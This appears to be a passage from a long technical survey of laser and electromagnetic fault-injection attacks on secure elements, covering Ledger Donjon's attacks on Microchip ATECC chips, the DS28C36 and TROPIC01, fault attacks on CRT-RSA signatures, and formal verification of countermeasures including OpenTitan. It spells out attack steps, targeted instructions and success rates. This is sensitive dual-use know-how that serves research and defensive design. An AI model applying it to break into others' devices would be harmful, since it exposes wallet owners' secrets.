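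The next version, the ATECC608B, is the target of the chain of three attacks described in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) and in a later talk with the same title (Heriveaux, 2023). Microchip had raised the number of checks from two to as many as eight and added random delays, which Hériveaux had suggested. The silicon was unchanged. By following the chip's timing in real time, Hériveaux got past all eight checks with eight faults, but the data came back wrong, possibly because the chip derives its decryption key from the settings that the attack sets to zero.

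So the extra checks did stop this attack, if partly by luck. Hériveaux then tried illuminating the chip for almost the whole read command, which should have produced nothing but zeros. It produced a string of other values. The chip combines everything in this memory with a "mask", a fixed pattern that differs for each slot and each chip, using the XOR operation. XOR with zero changes nothing, so the chip had output the mask itself:

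```
normal operation    secret = decrypt(stored data XOR mask)
under the laser     secret = 0 XOR mask = mask
```

Under the laser, in other words, the chip works with a "secret" that the attacker knows. The full attack uses this three times:

1. The attacker extracts the masks of two slots. This works about 50% of the time.
2. The chip asks the wallet's main processor to prove that it knows a shared secret. The laser makes the chip use the mask instead of that secret, so the attacker can compute the right answer. This works about 40% of the time.
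3. The chip derives a temporary encryption key from a stored secret. The laser again substitutes a mask, so the attacker can compute the key too. This works about 20% of the time.

An ordinary read command, with no fault injected, then returns the target data encrypted under a key the attacker has. The eight checks do not block this read because the chip's settings allow it.

The 2022 slides report success on three wallets. The 2023 summary describes three wallets that a manufacturer sent as a challenge, two of which broke while the team was removing or opening the chip. These may be different wallets. Either way, a thief who has stolen only one wallet can't break it and try another, as a laboratory can.

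Each new program blocked the previous attack, but none could stop the laser from zeroing what the processor read from memory. Hériveaux calls this memory the weakness of the whole family. The remedy in the 2022 slides is to scatter dummy reads with a known result among the real ones, so that a long pulse would corrupt some of the dummy reads and raise an alarm. The RP2350's guard value works on a similar principle, and Cullen's bypass of it suggests that the placement of the dummy reads would matter a good deal.

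### Weeks of single faults on the DS28C36

For the Coldcard Mk4, Coinkite added a chip from another manufacturer, the Analog Devices DS28C36. In *DeepCover DS28C36* (2023), Abdellatif and Hériveaux reported spending several weeks firing single pulses all over this chip while it rejected requests to read a protected page of memory. The best they got was the content of a different, public page.

They then borrowed a statistical method from side-channel analysis. They recorded the chip's power consumption 100,000 times while it read an unprotected page, protected the page, and recorded another 100,000 attempts. For each moment in the recordings, Welch's t-test compares the two averages and takes into account how much they would differ by chance:

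```
t = (average A − average B) / √(variance A / 100,000 + variance B / 100,000)
```

Two moments stood out before the chip's behaviour visibly diverged, which suggested that it checks the page's protection twice. The team injected one fault at each moment and read the page in 99% of attempts. They could not read pages with private keys, because the chip returned only a fixed value that they could not identify.

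The second check added weeks to the attackers' work. Abdellatif and Hériveaux say the attack can be reproduced within a day, so the check would delay the next attacker very little. Under ENISA's scoring rules, most of the original effort would count toward the discovery phase.

Coinkite's *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* points out that the attack did not reveal anyone's Bitcoin seed. The Mk4 stores the seed encrypted on one secure element, and an attacker must break that chip, the DS28C36 and the main processor to get the key. Ledger Donjon had by then attacked all three types of chip, but a thief would have to open all three from the same wallet without ruining any of them. That requirement is probably a better defence than a few more checks on one chip.

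### How the odds combine

The main argument for repeating a check is that an attacker then needs two faults to work in the same attempt, and their probabilities multiply. If each fault works once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other, the chance that both work is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. At 30 attempts a second, the rate of IOActive's test rig, a single fault would take about half a minute on average and the pair more than nine hours.

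The argument fails if one of the faults is easy. At 90%, a fault leaves the odds almost unchanged, because 0.9 × 1/1,000 is still about one in 1,111. It also fails if the attacker can complete one stage, keep the result, and then work on the other. With success rates *p* and *q*, the average number of attempts is:

```
both faults in the same attempt       1 / (p × q)
each stage repeated until it works    1/p + 1/q
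```

| Faults needed | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| One at 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two at 1 in 1,000, in the same attempt | 1,000,000 |
| One at 90% and one at 1 in 1,000, in the same attempt | About 1,111 |
| Two at 1 in 1,000, each stage repeated separately | 2,000 |

An attacker can reuse the ATECC608B's masks because they don't change, so the 50% step has to succeed only once for each slot. If the other two steps must succeed one after the other, the chance is 40% × 20%, or 8%, so they take about a dozen tries on average.

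These calculations assume fixed success rates, but an attacker can improve them. Hériveaux regards 5% as a good rate for a single fault. Four faults at 5% each would all succeed once in 160,000 attempts, and each attempt would risk destroying the chip. After tuning, all four faults on the ATECC608A succeeded in 79.8% of attempts.

Tuning several faults is hard if the attacker learns nothing until all of them work, so in the 2020 paper Hériveaux had recommended looking for attacks that need only one. The ATECC608A returned the same error message however far the attack got, but its power consumption showed how long it had worked on the command, and therefore how many checks the attack had passed. This let Hériveaux adjust one fault at a time. The later checks also resembled the earlier ones, so their timing was easy to work out.

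A designer who simply copies a check may therefore gain much less than the multiplication suggests. Hiding how far a command has progressed would help more, as would using checks that the same kind of fault can't defeat. A limit on attempts also helps. If a chip disabled itself after 100 failures, a fault that works once in 1,000 attempts would break about one chip in ten, while two such faults in the same attempt would break about one in 10,000. But the chip must be able to record its failures, and Ledger Donjon seems to have prevented this on the Tangem card by cutting the power.

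### TROPIC01 and a single comparison

TROPIC01 is made by the Prague company Tropic Square, which publishes most of the chip's circuit design and firmware. The unpublished parts include the laser detectors and the main processor's boot code. In the datasheet, Tropic Square (2025) lists laser attacks among those the chip is protected against. Trezor, a hardware wallet maker that competes with Ledger, uses the chip in its Safe 7 wallet.

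Tropic Square gave Ledger Donjon samples to examine. According to Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, the project started on 23 December 2025 and the first successful attack came on 26 January 2026.

The attack targeted the firmware update. The chip receives new firmware in pieces, each of which contains a hash of the next. The opening message contains a hash of the first piece and the vendor's digital signature. A valid signature authenticates the whole chain, because an altered piece would no longer match its hash. An attacker can easily compute matching hashes for modified firmware but cannot forge the signature. If the chip accepts an invalid signature just once, it will therefore accept all of the modified firmware.

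A coprocessor does the mathematics for this check, and its boot code is public. After a long calculation, the code ends roughly like this:

```
1  compare the computed value with the one in the signature
2  if they match, jump to step 5
3  record "invalid"
4  jump to step 6
5  record "valid"
6  stop
```

If the processor skips step 4, it goes on to step 5 and overwrites "invalid" with "valid". The boot code compares only once, but in the coprocessor's ordinary firmware, the programmers wrote a similar comparison twice for the signatures it creates and explained in a comment that this is meant to prevent fault injection.

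The program records that a signature is valid by writing a long pattern of the kind that Ledger Donjon later recommended to Tangem. This doesn't help here, because the program writes the pattern whenever it reaches step 5.

Ledger Donjon fired a laser pulse near the end of the check, and the chip accepted an invalid signature. The chip may have skipped a jump, but Ledger Donjon does not know the exact mechanism, and Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) places the fault in the exchange between the coprocessor and the main processor. Ledger Donjon first worked with the laser detectors switched off. After switching them on, it could still inject faults at some of the same positions without triggering an alarm.

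The modified firmware was now in the chip's memory but would not run, because the chip checks the signature again at every start. The same kind of fault bypassed this check too. To show that the modified firmware was running, the team had it put the word "HACK" at the beginning of the chip's identification number.

Together, the two faults took about an hour on average. They did not have to succeed in the same attempt, since the firmware stays in memory once the chip has accepted it, but the start-up fault has to be repeated every time the chip powers up. Trezor's *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure* concludes that nobody can use the attack to sell tampered wallets that keep running malicious firmware on their own.

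### The store that held for a while

According to Tropic Square, an attacker who controls the firmware can get the user data and elliptic-curve keys on the chip, because the firmware protects them. TROPIC01 has another store, called MAC-and-Destroy, which was supposed to withstand even an attacker with that control. It releases a secret only for the correct input and allows a limited number of tries. The Safe 7 uses it to protect the PIN.

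The main processor cannot directly access this store. Separate circuits assemble the store's keys from fuses and from tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. A hardware barrier blocks the processor from the part of flash memory that holds the store's data. Malicious firmware can therefore request a secret from the store, but cannot read it directly or reset the number of tries.

Ledger Donjon tried for a month to get through the barrier with the laser and failed. It concluded that the security boundary is in the silicon rather than the firmware.

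Tropic Square then examined the boundary and found a way for malicious firmware to access the protected data. It told Ledger Donjon this without revealing the method. Ledger Donjon re-examined the chip and found vulnerabilities that together completely defeat the store. Neither has published the details, so it isn't clear whether they found the same thing. As far as Ledger Donjon knows, an attacker still has to get malicious firmware onto the chip first.

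A month of failed attacks by one of the most experienced teams in the field was thus fairly weak evidence that the store was secure. Just knowing that a flaw existed led the team to try again, and this time it succeeded. Certification laboratories face the same problem, because when they find nothing in the allotted time, there is usually no one to tell them they missed something.

### A mitigation that cost the attacker little

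Tropic Square can't correct the boot code in chips it has already made. For these, it recommends switching off maintenance mode, the state in which the chip accepts updates. An attacker then has to get the chip into that mode before attacking the signature check. In April 2026 the company sent Ledger Donjon five chips configured this way, along with firmware signed with an invalid key. The firmware would reveal a secret if the team could run it.

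The team suspected that the chip would fall back to maintenance mode if it found no valid firmware at start-up, regardless of its settings. So they used the laser to make the check fail on valid firmware. This worked almost 90% of the time, and the team could try many times a second because the check happens early in start-up.

This fault was predictably much easier, because almost any error in a long calculation makes a valid signature look invalid, whereas very few errors make an invalid one look valid. The mitigation meant the attack required another fault, but that fault was easy to inject, and the chip responded to a failed check by entering a state in which an attacker could do more.

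The attack now needed three faults. Two of them, one to reach maintenance mode and one to get the update accepted, had to work in succession. With the first at 90%, this should have lengthened that stage by only about a ninth, plus the time for the extra step. Ledger Donjon reports that the whole attack became slower but still consistently took less than an hour. (The earlier average of about an hour came from tests without synchronisation to the chip's power consumption, so the two times are hard to compare.)

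### What the manufacturers say

Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity as medium, at 5.7 out of 10 on a standard scale. An attacker needs possession of the device, expert knowledge and more than €30,000 of equipment, and has to grind open the chip's package. The company knows of no real-world use of the attack. It attributes the vulnerability to the combination of too little protection in a critical piece of code and laser detectors that an attacker can avoid. All production chips sold so far are affected.

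Trezor (2026) tells customers that their money is safe and that they need not do anything. This assurance depends mostly on the wallet's design. The Safe 7 keeps neither the wallet's keys nor the backup on TROPIC01, and it divides the protection of the PIN among three chips from different manufacturers. By Trezor's own description, the attack reduces three physical barriers to two, so customers have lost some of the protection they paid for. Trezor's assessment seems fair, although the company has an obvious interest in making it.

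In June 2026, Tropic Square expected to deliver a revised chip at the end of the year. The company says it has hardened the boot code, improved how the chip handles sensor data, and fixed the weakness in MAC-and-Destroy, whose details it plans to publish in spring 2027. According to the advisory, the revision makes this particular attack "unfeasible", though nobody can entirely rule out laser attacks on standard chips. Microchip's two revisions also stopped the attacks they targeted, so the new chip will be easier to judge once someone has attacked it.

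### Whether publishing the design helped the attackers

Being able to read the code clearly helped Ledger Donjon attack TROPIC01. They noticed that everything in the coprocessor's program depended on a few instructions at the end, and targeted those. With the ATECC chips, Hériveaux had to guess at the program from its power consumption and only gradually worked out which checks it contained.

It is harder to say how much time this saved. The attack on the ATECC508A, whose design is secret, took less than a month to find, and the one on TROPIC01 took about five weeks. The comparison is rough because only TROPIC01 has laser detectors, and because the team had gained years of experience by then and received special samples from Tropic Square. Still, secrecy did not protect the Microchip chips for long once a capable team took an interest. The team also got around TROPIC01's laser detectors,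 which were among its few secret parts.

ENISA's scoring rules count secrecy as an obstacle to attackers, adding up to 14 points for knowledge of the product if the design is secret and none if it is public. To reach the same score, attacks on an open chip must take longer or need better equipment. But a secret design gets those points only if the attack requires the secret, and Hériveaux attacked the ATECC without having its program.

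Trezor favours open designs because, it argues, secret ones hide flaws from customers. It says it tested a widely used secure element in 2019, found vulnerabilities, and could not publish them because of a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders can't check this because Trezor doesn't name the chip. With TROPIC01, anyone can look up the single comparison and see what was wrong with it. Tropic Square also announced the flaw in MAC-and-Destroy, which its own staff had found, when it could have kept it quiet. But that was the company's choice, and a manufacturer with a secret design could do the same.

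Published attacks can't show which kind of chip is safer, because researchers mostly attack chips they can buy and write about. A closed chip with no published attacks may be stronger, or researchers may have had no access to it.

Publishing the code also did not guarantee that anyone would find the problem in time. The boot code went into production with one comparison, even though the same programmers' published signing code had two. The boot code cannot be changed after manufacture, so a reviewer who notices the difference then can help only buyers of the next chip. An open design is most useful against faults if someone examines it before production, as the developers of OpenTitan, another open chip, have tried to do with formal methods.

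## Proofs that include faults: RSA signatures and instruction skips

The proofs that Samsung, Gemalto and Thales used for their certificates assume that the hardware computes correctly. A proof can also account for faults by adding the errors an attacker is assumed to be able to cause to the model of the program. The aim is then to prove that none of these errors leads to a breach. Much of the early work of this kind concerns RSA signatures, where a single fault can reveal the whole key and the program is short enough to write as a few lines of arithmetic.

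### How one fault reveals an RSA key

An RSA key starts from two large prime numbers, p and q. Their product N is public, and so is a number e. The owner keeps p and q secret, along with an exponent d that anyone who knew both primes could calculate. The card signs a message m (for this purpose a number) with d, and anyone can check the signature s with e:

```
sign     s = m^d mod N
check    s^e mod N = m
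```

"Mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With the primes p = 11 and q = 13, N is 143. If e is 7, d can be 103, and the signature of the message 9 is 113.

In practice, N often has 2,048 bits, and raising numbers to huge powers modulo N takes a small chip a long time. A card that knows p and q can instead compute one result modulo p and another modulo q, then combine them. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one number below N matches both results. This method is about four times as fast, according to *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014), so practical implementations nearly always use it.

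Suppose that a fault changes the half modulo 11 from 3 to 4:

```
                     modulo 11    modulo 13    combined
correct                  3            9           113
fault in one half        4            9            48
```

The card outputs 48. An attacker who knows the message then needs two steps, the second of which finds a greatest common divisor (gcd):

```
48^7 mod 143 = 126
gcd(126 − 9, 143) = gcd(117, 143) = 13
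```

The signature 48 is still correct modulo 13, so checking it gives the right message modulo 13, and the difference of 117 is a multiple of 13. The signature is wrong modulo 11, so 117 is not a multiple of 11. The greatest common divisor of 117 and N is therefore 13. The attacker divides 143 by 13 to get 11, and can now calculate d. Computers find greatest common divisors quickly even for full-size RSA keys, whereas RSA's security depends on nobody being able to factor N directly.

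The original 1997 attack compared the faulty signature with a correct one of the same message. That works here too, since 113 − 48 = 65, which also shares only the factor 13 with 143. Almost any error while the card computes one of the halves is enough, and Rauzy and Guilley estimate that each half takes a smart card about eight milliseconds.

The attacker must know the exact number that the card signs, which is possible when the card uses an older, deterministic way of preparing messages. *Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) calls this method outdated and points to separate security proofs for some other ways of using RSA.

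### Checking the signature, and skipping the check

The obvious defence is for the card to check its own signature before releasing it, as Boneh and colleagues recommended. In the example, the check gives 126 instead of 9, so the card reports an error and keeps 48 to itself:

```
1  compute the half modulo p
2  compute the half modulo q
3  combine the halves into s
4  if s^e mod N is not m, stop with an error
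5  output s
```

Step 4 has the same weakness as the jump in a PIN check. An attacker who disturbs step 1 and then makes the processor skip the jump in step 4 still gets the 48.

*Multi fault laser attacks on protected CRT-RSA* (Trichina and Korkikyan, 2010) reports what it describes as the first practical two-fault laser attack on a protected cryptographic program. Others had managed two voltage glitches on an older 8-bit chip, but Trichina and Korkikyan suspected that nobody had taken that attack very seriously. Their own target was a modern 32-bit microcontroller, though not a secure element. According to the slides for their talk *Two Fault Laser Attacks* (2010), one laser pulse hit the exponentiation and another bypassed the comparison, which could be done in several ways, such as skipping the call to the comparison function or the jump that follows it. Breaking the unprotected signature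 took a day and breaking the protected one took a week, and the slides list "sheer luck" as one of the model's parameters.

### Shamir's check and Aumüller's repair

Checking the whole signature also has a cost. The card needs e, which it does not always store with the key, and if e is large the check doubles the computing time. Designers therefore looked for something cheaper. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, proposed computing the halves modulo p × r and q × r, where r is a small prime. Both halves then also contain the signature modulo r, and the card can compare the two. With r = 5, the example becomes:

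```
                  with r included    modulo 5    without r
half for p = 11         14              4            3
half for q = 13          9              4            9
```

Both halves leave 4 after division by 5, so the card accepts them. It then removes r, which leaves 3 and 9, and combines these into 113 as before. If a fault turns the 14 into 15, the remainder becomes 0 and the card detects the error. With r this small, a random error would go undetected one time in five, but with a 32-bit r it would go undetected about one time in four billion.

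The check can miss a fault because the card compares 14 with 9 but combines 3 with 9. If a fault changes the 3 into a 4 after the card has removed r, the comparison still succeeds and the card outputs 48. In 2002, Aumüller and colleagues published a version that also compares the combined result with the original halves. It would catch this fault because 48 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, while 14 leaves 3.

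It is hard to rule out other gaps by inspection, so Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*, wrote a tool called finja that tries every fault in a precisely defined model. In this model, the attacker can set any intermediate value, including the result of a check, to zero or to a random number. The change may be permanent or may affect only one reading of the value (a transient fault). The attacker cannot permanently alter the stored key or the message, and cannot change the order of the steps.

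The proof must show that no such fault makes the 1997 attack possible. The attack works if the output differs from the correct signature but agrees with it modulo p or modulo q, as 48 and 113 agree modulo 13. Finja stores the computation as a tree of symbols. For each part in turn, it replaces that part with zero or an unknown value, simplifies the result using the rules of arithmetic, and tests whether the attack works. If a necessary rule is missing, finja may report an attack that does not exist, which a person then has to investigate.

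| Version | Possible single faults | Dangerous if random | Dangerous if zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Shamir | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Shamir, including transient faults | 66 | 24 | 22 |
| Aumüller | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Aumüller, including transient faults | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Shamir's version has a slightly larger number of dangerous faults than the unprotected one, because its extra steps give an attacker more targets. It is no worse in practice, since the attacker has to hit an operation as short as a subtraction instead of a long exponentiation. Rauzy and Guilley still consider such attacks feasible and advise against using Shamir's version. Aumüller's version withstands any single fault in the model.

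### Vigilant's countermeasure under two fault models

In 2008, David Vigilant published another cheap check, which two teams later analysed with different fault models. It disguises the message so that it equals 1 + r modulo r². When the card raises this number to the power d, every term beyond the second contains r² and vanishes:

```
(1 + r)^d  =  1 + d·r + (terms containing r²)  =  1 + d·r   modulo r²
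```

For example, if r = 3 and the exponent is 7, then 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. The prediction, 1 + 7 × 3 = 22, leaves the same remainder. The card can therefore use a single multiplication to predict the result of a long exponentiation modulo r².

The first of the two analyses came from Christofi, Chetali and colleagues (2012), in *Formal verification of an implementation of CRT-RSA Vigilant's algorithm*. Vigilant was one of the team, and Chetali had worked on Gemalto's Java Card proof. They wrote the faults into the program itself. An extra variable f selects which fault occurs, if any, as in this made-up fragment:

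```
original              with faults
total = a + b         if f = 1, set a to 0
                      total = a + b
result = total × c    if f = 2, set total to 0
                      result = total × c
```

A fault in a variable has no effect until the program next reads it, so it is enough to consider one fault before each read. The team then used Frama-C, the tool that Thales later chose for its virtual machine, to check that the output is the correct signature when f is 0, and either the correct signature or an error message for any other f.

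Christofi, Chetali and colleagues (2013), in *Formal verification of a CRT-RSA implementation against fault attacks*, assume an attacker who can cause one fault per signature, can only set variables to zero, and cannot change the outcome of a check. For most dangerous faults, the chance of escaping detection was tiny but not zero, and the team had to calculate it by hand. A fault gets past a check modulo r² with a probability of about 2^(−2t+1), where t is the length of r in bits. For a 32-bit r, that is about one in nine quintillion. Faults in parts of the secret exponent, however, always produced a faulty signature from which an attacker could learn something. The team adds that these faults pose no danger under the fault model for which Vigilant designed the countermeasure.

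Rauzy and Guilley criticise this proof for using reduced number sizes to keep it manageable, for covering only pseudocode, and above all for considering only faults that set values to zero. When they used finja to test random values as well, they found a gap in Vigilant's original version that a proof limited to zeros cannot reveal. Near the end, the card multiplies p by q to get N and uses N in its last check. If a random error affects p during this multiplication, the wrong N appears on both sides of the check and cancels out.

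Human experts had not done much better. In 2010, Coron and colleagues had reported and repaired three weaknesses in Vigilant's countermeasure, but Finja confirmed only one. The other two came from a shortcut that Coron and colleagues assumed programmers would take, but that is not in the original. Rauzy and Guilley also found that two of the nine checks in the repaired version were unnecessary, and proved that removing any of the other seven would leave it vulnerable to a single fault. For a chip maker, identifying unnecessary checks may be the best commercial argument for such a proof, because every check takes time.

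### More than one fault

Aumüller's version withstands any one fault but fails against two if one of them zeroes the result of a check. In a model where faults cannot affect the checks, an attacker needs three. The last check raises each half to a power derived from the other half's exponent and compares the results. Two of the faults set both powers to zero. Any nonzero number to the power of zero is 1, so the check compares 1 with 1 and succeeds even though the third fault corrupts the signature.

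Rauzy and Guilley showed that any number of random errors is harmless if the countermeasure detects one of them, because a random error practically never makes a failed comparison succeed. No fixed countermeasure withstands an unlimited number of zeroed values or skipped instructions, but a designer can choose a number n and repeat every check n times. The attacker then needs one fault to corrupt the signature and n more to get past the checks. The repetition adds little computation because the comparisons use small numbers. However, Hériveaux later used two laser faults to get past two checks in a single command on Microchip's ATECC608A.

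Some designers try to avoid checks that a fault could skip. In an "infective" countermeasure, the card calculates a number that is 1 if everything is in order and raises the signature to that power. An exponent of 1 leaves the signature unchanged, while any other makes it useless to the attacker. Rauzy and Guilley recommend this form as a rule of thumb because it has no jump to skip. They also broke an infective countermeasure designed to withstand two faults. One fault set half of the signature to zero and the other set its checksum to zero, so the two matched.

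Trichina and Korkikyan broke another infective design even more easily, using a single fault, and found the attack easy to repeat once they had learned to skip function calls. The two teams examined different designs, so this does not contradict the rule of thumb, but removing the jumps clearly does not solve the problem.

### Running every instruction twice

The RSA countermeasures depend on properties of RSA, so they can't protect a PIN check. A more general approach is to protect individual instructions. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (Moro, Heydemann and colleagues, 2014) replaces each instruction with a short sequence that has the same effect even if the processor skips any one instruction in it. This works for nearly all of the 151 instructions in Thumb-2, an instruction set for the ARM processors found in many small devices.

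Often the sequence is just the same instruction twice. If the processor skips the first jump in a PIN check, it executes the second and ends up in the right place. This fails when an instruction changes its own input, because adding a number twice gives the wrong total. The program then has to copy the old value to a spare register first:

```
original            replacement
r3 = r1 + r2        r3 = r1 + r2
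                    r3 = r1 + r2

r1 = r1 + r3        spare = r1
                    spare = r1
                    r1 = spare + r3
                    r1 = spare + r3
```

Simply duplicating a function call would run the function twice. The replacement instead stores the return address and then duplicates only the jump to the function. The function returns to a point after both jumps, so the program reaches the second jump only if the processor skipped the first.

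Moro and colleagues proved these sequences correct with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. For each instruction, they modelled the original and its replacement, and gave both models the same starting values. The second model allowed at most one skip, which could occur at any point. The model checker had to confirm that both models always finish with the same results. They did not need to analyse whole programs, because a sequence that ends in the right state gives the next one the right starting state.

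To keep the models small, Moro and colleagues used 4-bit registers instead of 32-bit ones, and each check took less than a second. With 16-bit registers, almost all checks took less than a minute, but the check for a multiplication that adds to an earlier result took 29 hours. Above 24 bits, the tool could not handle every instruction. The outcomes were the same for all the sizes they tried, which suggests but does not prove that they would be the same for 32 bits.

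The method also exposed a limit in the replacement for additions that read the carry bit from a previous calculation and then overwrite it. After any skip, this replacement gives the right sum but may leave wrong status bits, so it is safe only if the program does not use those bits afterwards.

The protection roughly doubles or triples both running time and program size:

| Program | Extra running time | Extra size |
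|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 114% | 202% |
| AES, another implementation | 186% | 190% |
| SHA-0, a hash function | 123% | 178% |
| AES, last two rounds only | 19% | 282% |

Protecting only the last two rounds of AES, where faults are easiest to exploit, avoids most of the slowdown. But it makes the program even larger than full protection does, presumably because the program then needs both a protected and an unprotected copy of the same steps.

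### One pulse, two instructions

The proof allows only one skip. Moro and colleagues argued that hitting two instructions a few clock cycles apart needed expensive equipment and was not yet a realistic threat. Their argument was debatable even then, because Rauzy and Guilley described a high-end test bench that could repeat its pulses more than once per clock cycle.

A second pulse turned out to be unnecessary. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks*, tested the sequences with electromagnetic pulses on an ARM microcontroller. This chip fetches 32 bits from memory at a time, but many of its instructions are only 16 bits long. Two copies of a short instruction can therefore arrive together:

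```
short form    one fetch:     [ jump | jump ]
long form     two fetches:   [    jump    ]  [    jump    ]
```

A single pulse apparently corrupted both copies, and the sequence for function calls gave little protection. When Moro and colleagues forced the program to use the 32-bit form of each instruction, the same sequence became very effective, though a few faults still got through. The long form also makes a corrupted instruction more likely to stop the program with an error, because few 32-bit patterns are valid instructions. Most 16-bit patterns are valid, so a corrupted short instruction often turns into a different one that the processor will execute.

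They also tested another team's older countermeasure, which loads a value twice into different registers and compares the two. With short instructions, faults succeeded at more moments against this protected version than against the single unprotected instruction.

The theorem about single skips is still true after these experiments, but it does not apply to a chip on which one pulse can remove two instructions. The RSA proofs are limited in the same way. Each protects against exactly the faults in its model, and designers can learn whether the model fits the chip only by taking measurements, not by improving the proof. In this case, one pulse could remove two instructions because of the width of a memory fetch, which is not part of a description of the instruction set. A model of the circuit itself would include it, and OpenTitan's developers work at that level.

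Measurement can in turn improve the protection. Moro and colleagues only had to change the form of the instructions, not their sequences or their proof. But the fix suits their particular processor and memory, and a chip that fetches 64 bits at a time might well need a different one.

### Tools for programs under several faults

Writing a proof for each countermeasure is slow, so researchers have built tools that search ordinary programs for successful attacks. Many use symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs, so one run covers all inputs that take the same path. To include faults, the tool adds a switch for each possible fault, much like Christofi's variable f, and limits how many may be on at once.

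*A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues, 2023) uses Lazart, a tool from the University of Grenoble Alpes, to analyse a function that compares two four-digit PINs. The function initially sets its result to a match and changes it if it finds a difference. Each fault in the model inverts one test. The simplest attack inverts the test that keeps the comparison loop running, so the function leaves the loop before comparing any digits and reports a match.

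Boespflug and colleagues then added checks, including one that the loop had reached the end. Lazart counted the distinct attacks on each version when all four digits are wrong:

| Faults used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With added checks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every attack still exists but now takes twice as many faults, because the attacker also has to invert each added check. Lazart also showed that one of the added checks was not involved in any successful attack, so the programmer can leave it out. The analysis treats all faults as equally easy to inject, which they rarely are on a real chip.

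Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks*, object to modelling faults as inverted tests. They argue that an attacker can hardly flip a test result on purpose, and that a fault usually makes the processor skip a jump instead. The difference matters because some jumps involve no test. For example, after the first branch of an if-else statement, a program normally jumps over the second. If the processor skips that jump, it executes both branches, which an inverted test cannot cause.

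TROPIC01's signature check records "invalid" and then has to jump over the instruction that records "valid". A tool that only inverts tests would have flagged the comparison, but repeating the comparison before that point would have left the later jump exposed to a skip. Rauzy and Guilley's RSA work has a similar gap because it treats a skipped branch as a false condition, which doesn't cover unconditional jumps.

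Lazart can also handle this case, because it has a separate fault model for running the second branch after the first. Zhou and Wang's criticism therefore applies more to the choice of fault model than to symbolic execution in general.

They also made the analysis faster. The number of paths through a program grows rapidly with its size, and every possible fault adds more. Different paths often end with the same steps, so their tool summarises an ending it has already analysed and skips it when no new violation can result. In a small example, it followed only two of five paths to the end. On 112 test programs, this made the analysis up to several orders of magnitude faster than the same method without the shortcut, and the tool found violations that inverted tests had missed.

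Zhou and Wang leave out corrupted data, which they consider harder for an attacker to predict or control. That seems reasonable for many glitches, but it would have been the wrong choice for Microchip's ATECC608A, where Hériveaux relied on zeroed bytes.

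## OpenTitan: checking a chip design against faults before manufacture

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a secure element. Its developers and outside researchers have checked parts of it against faults at the level of individual logic gates, while mistakes were still cheap to correct. These checks assume only that some gate or register takes a wrong value, and a solver works out how that affects the design. Proofs about software, such as those for RSA signatures, have to assume what a fault does to the program.

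### The chip and its defences

A consortium led by Google, the non-profit company lowRISC, Western Digital and Giesecke+Devrient has worked on OpenTitan since 2018, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first chip, Earl Grey, and production began in February 2025, according to OpenTitan's timeline. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google's data centres would start using it later that year. In July, lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) set out plans for a successor. Nuvoton's chips are not for sale on the open market, according to lowRISC, but anyone can read the design.

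OpenTitan is a "root of trust", the part of a computer that stores keys and checks that software is authorised before it runs. If an attacker can make it accept unsigned software, later checks that rely on it give little protection.

*SCRAMBLE-CFI* (Nasahl and Mangard, 2023) lists the defences around Ibex, the chip's small processor. Error-detecting codes protect the memories, the registers and the connections between them. The processor calculates the address of the next instruction twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. A special compiler puts an illegal instruction after certain jumps, so skipping the jump causes an error.

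The strongest defence is lockstep. A second copy of Ibex runs the same program a few clock cycles behind the first, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. Because of the delay, a glitch affecting both copies hits them at different points in the program.

### Asking a solver for an undetected fault

Ordinary tests run a circuit without faults, so they reveal little about a comparator that reacts only to faults. To check such a comparator before manufacture, engineers start from the netlist, a list of all the circuit's gates and the wires between them. A synthesis program produces the netlist from the designers' source code.

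A made-up example shows the method. Suppose that a chip stores one setting, "debugging allowed", in two registers, A and B. Both contain 0, which means no. The rest of the chip reads A, and a comparator raises an alarm if A and B differ:

| Fault | A | B | Chip reads | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A flips | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B flips | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A and B flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
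| A and the comparator's output flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

An attacker wants the chip to read 1 without an alarm, which takes two faults. To put this to a solver, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if there is a fault in A, in B or in the comparator's output, and 0 otherwise. The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1:

```
value read     =  a
alarm          =  a ⊕ b ⊕ c
wanted         value read = 1  and  alarm = 0
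fault limit    a + b + c ≤ k
```

For *k* = 1, the solver shows that no solution exists, so the circuit detects every harmful single fault in this model. For *k* = 2, it finds the two attacks in the table. Someone could check these eight combinations by hand, but a real circuit has thousands of places where a fault could occur, and the solver must also check every possible value of the inputs that the engineer leaves open.

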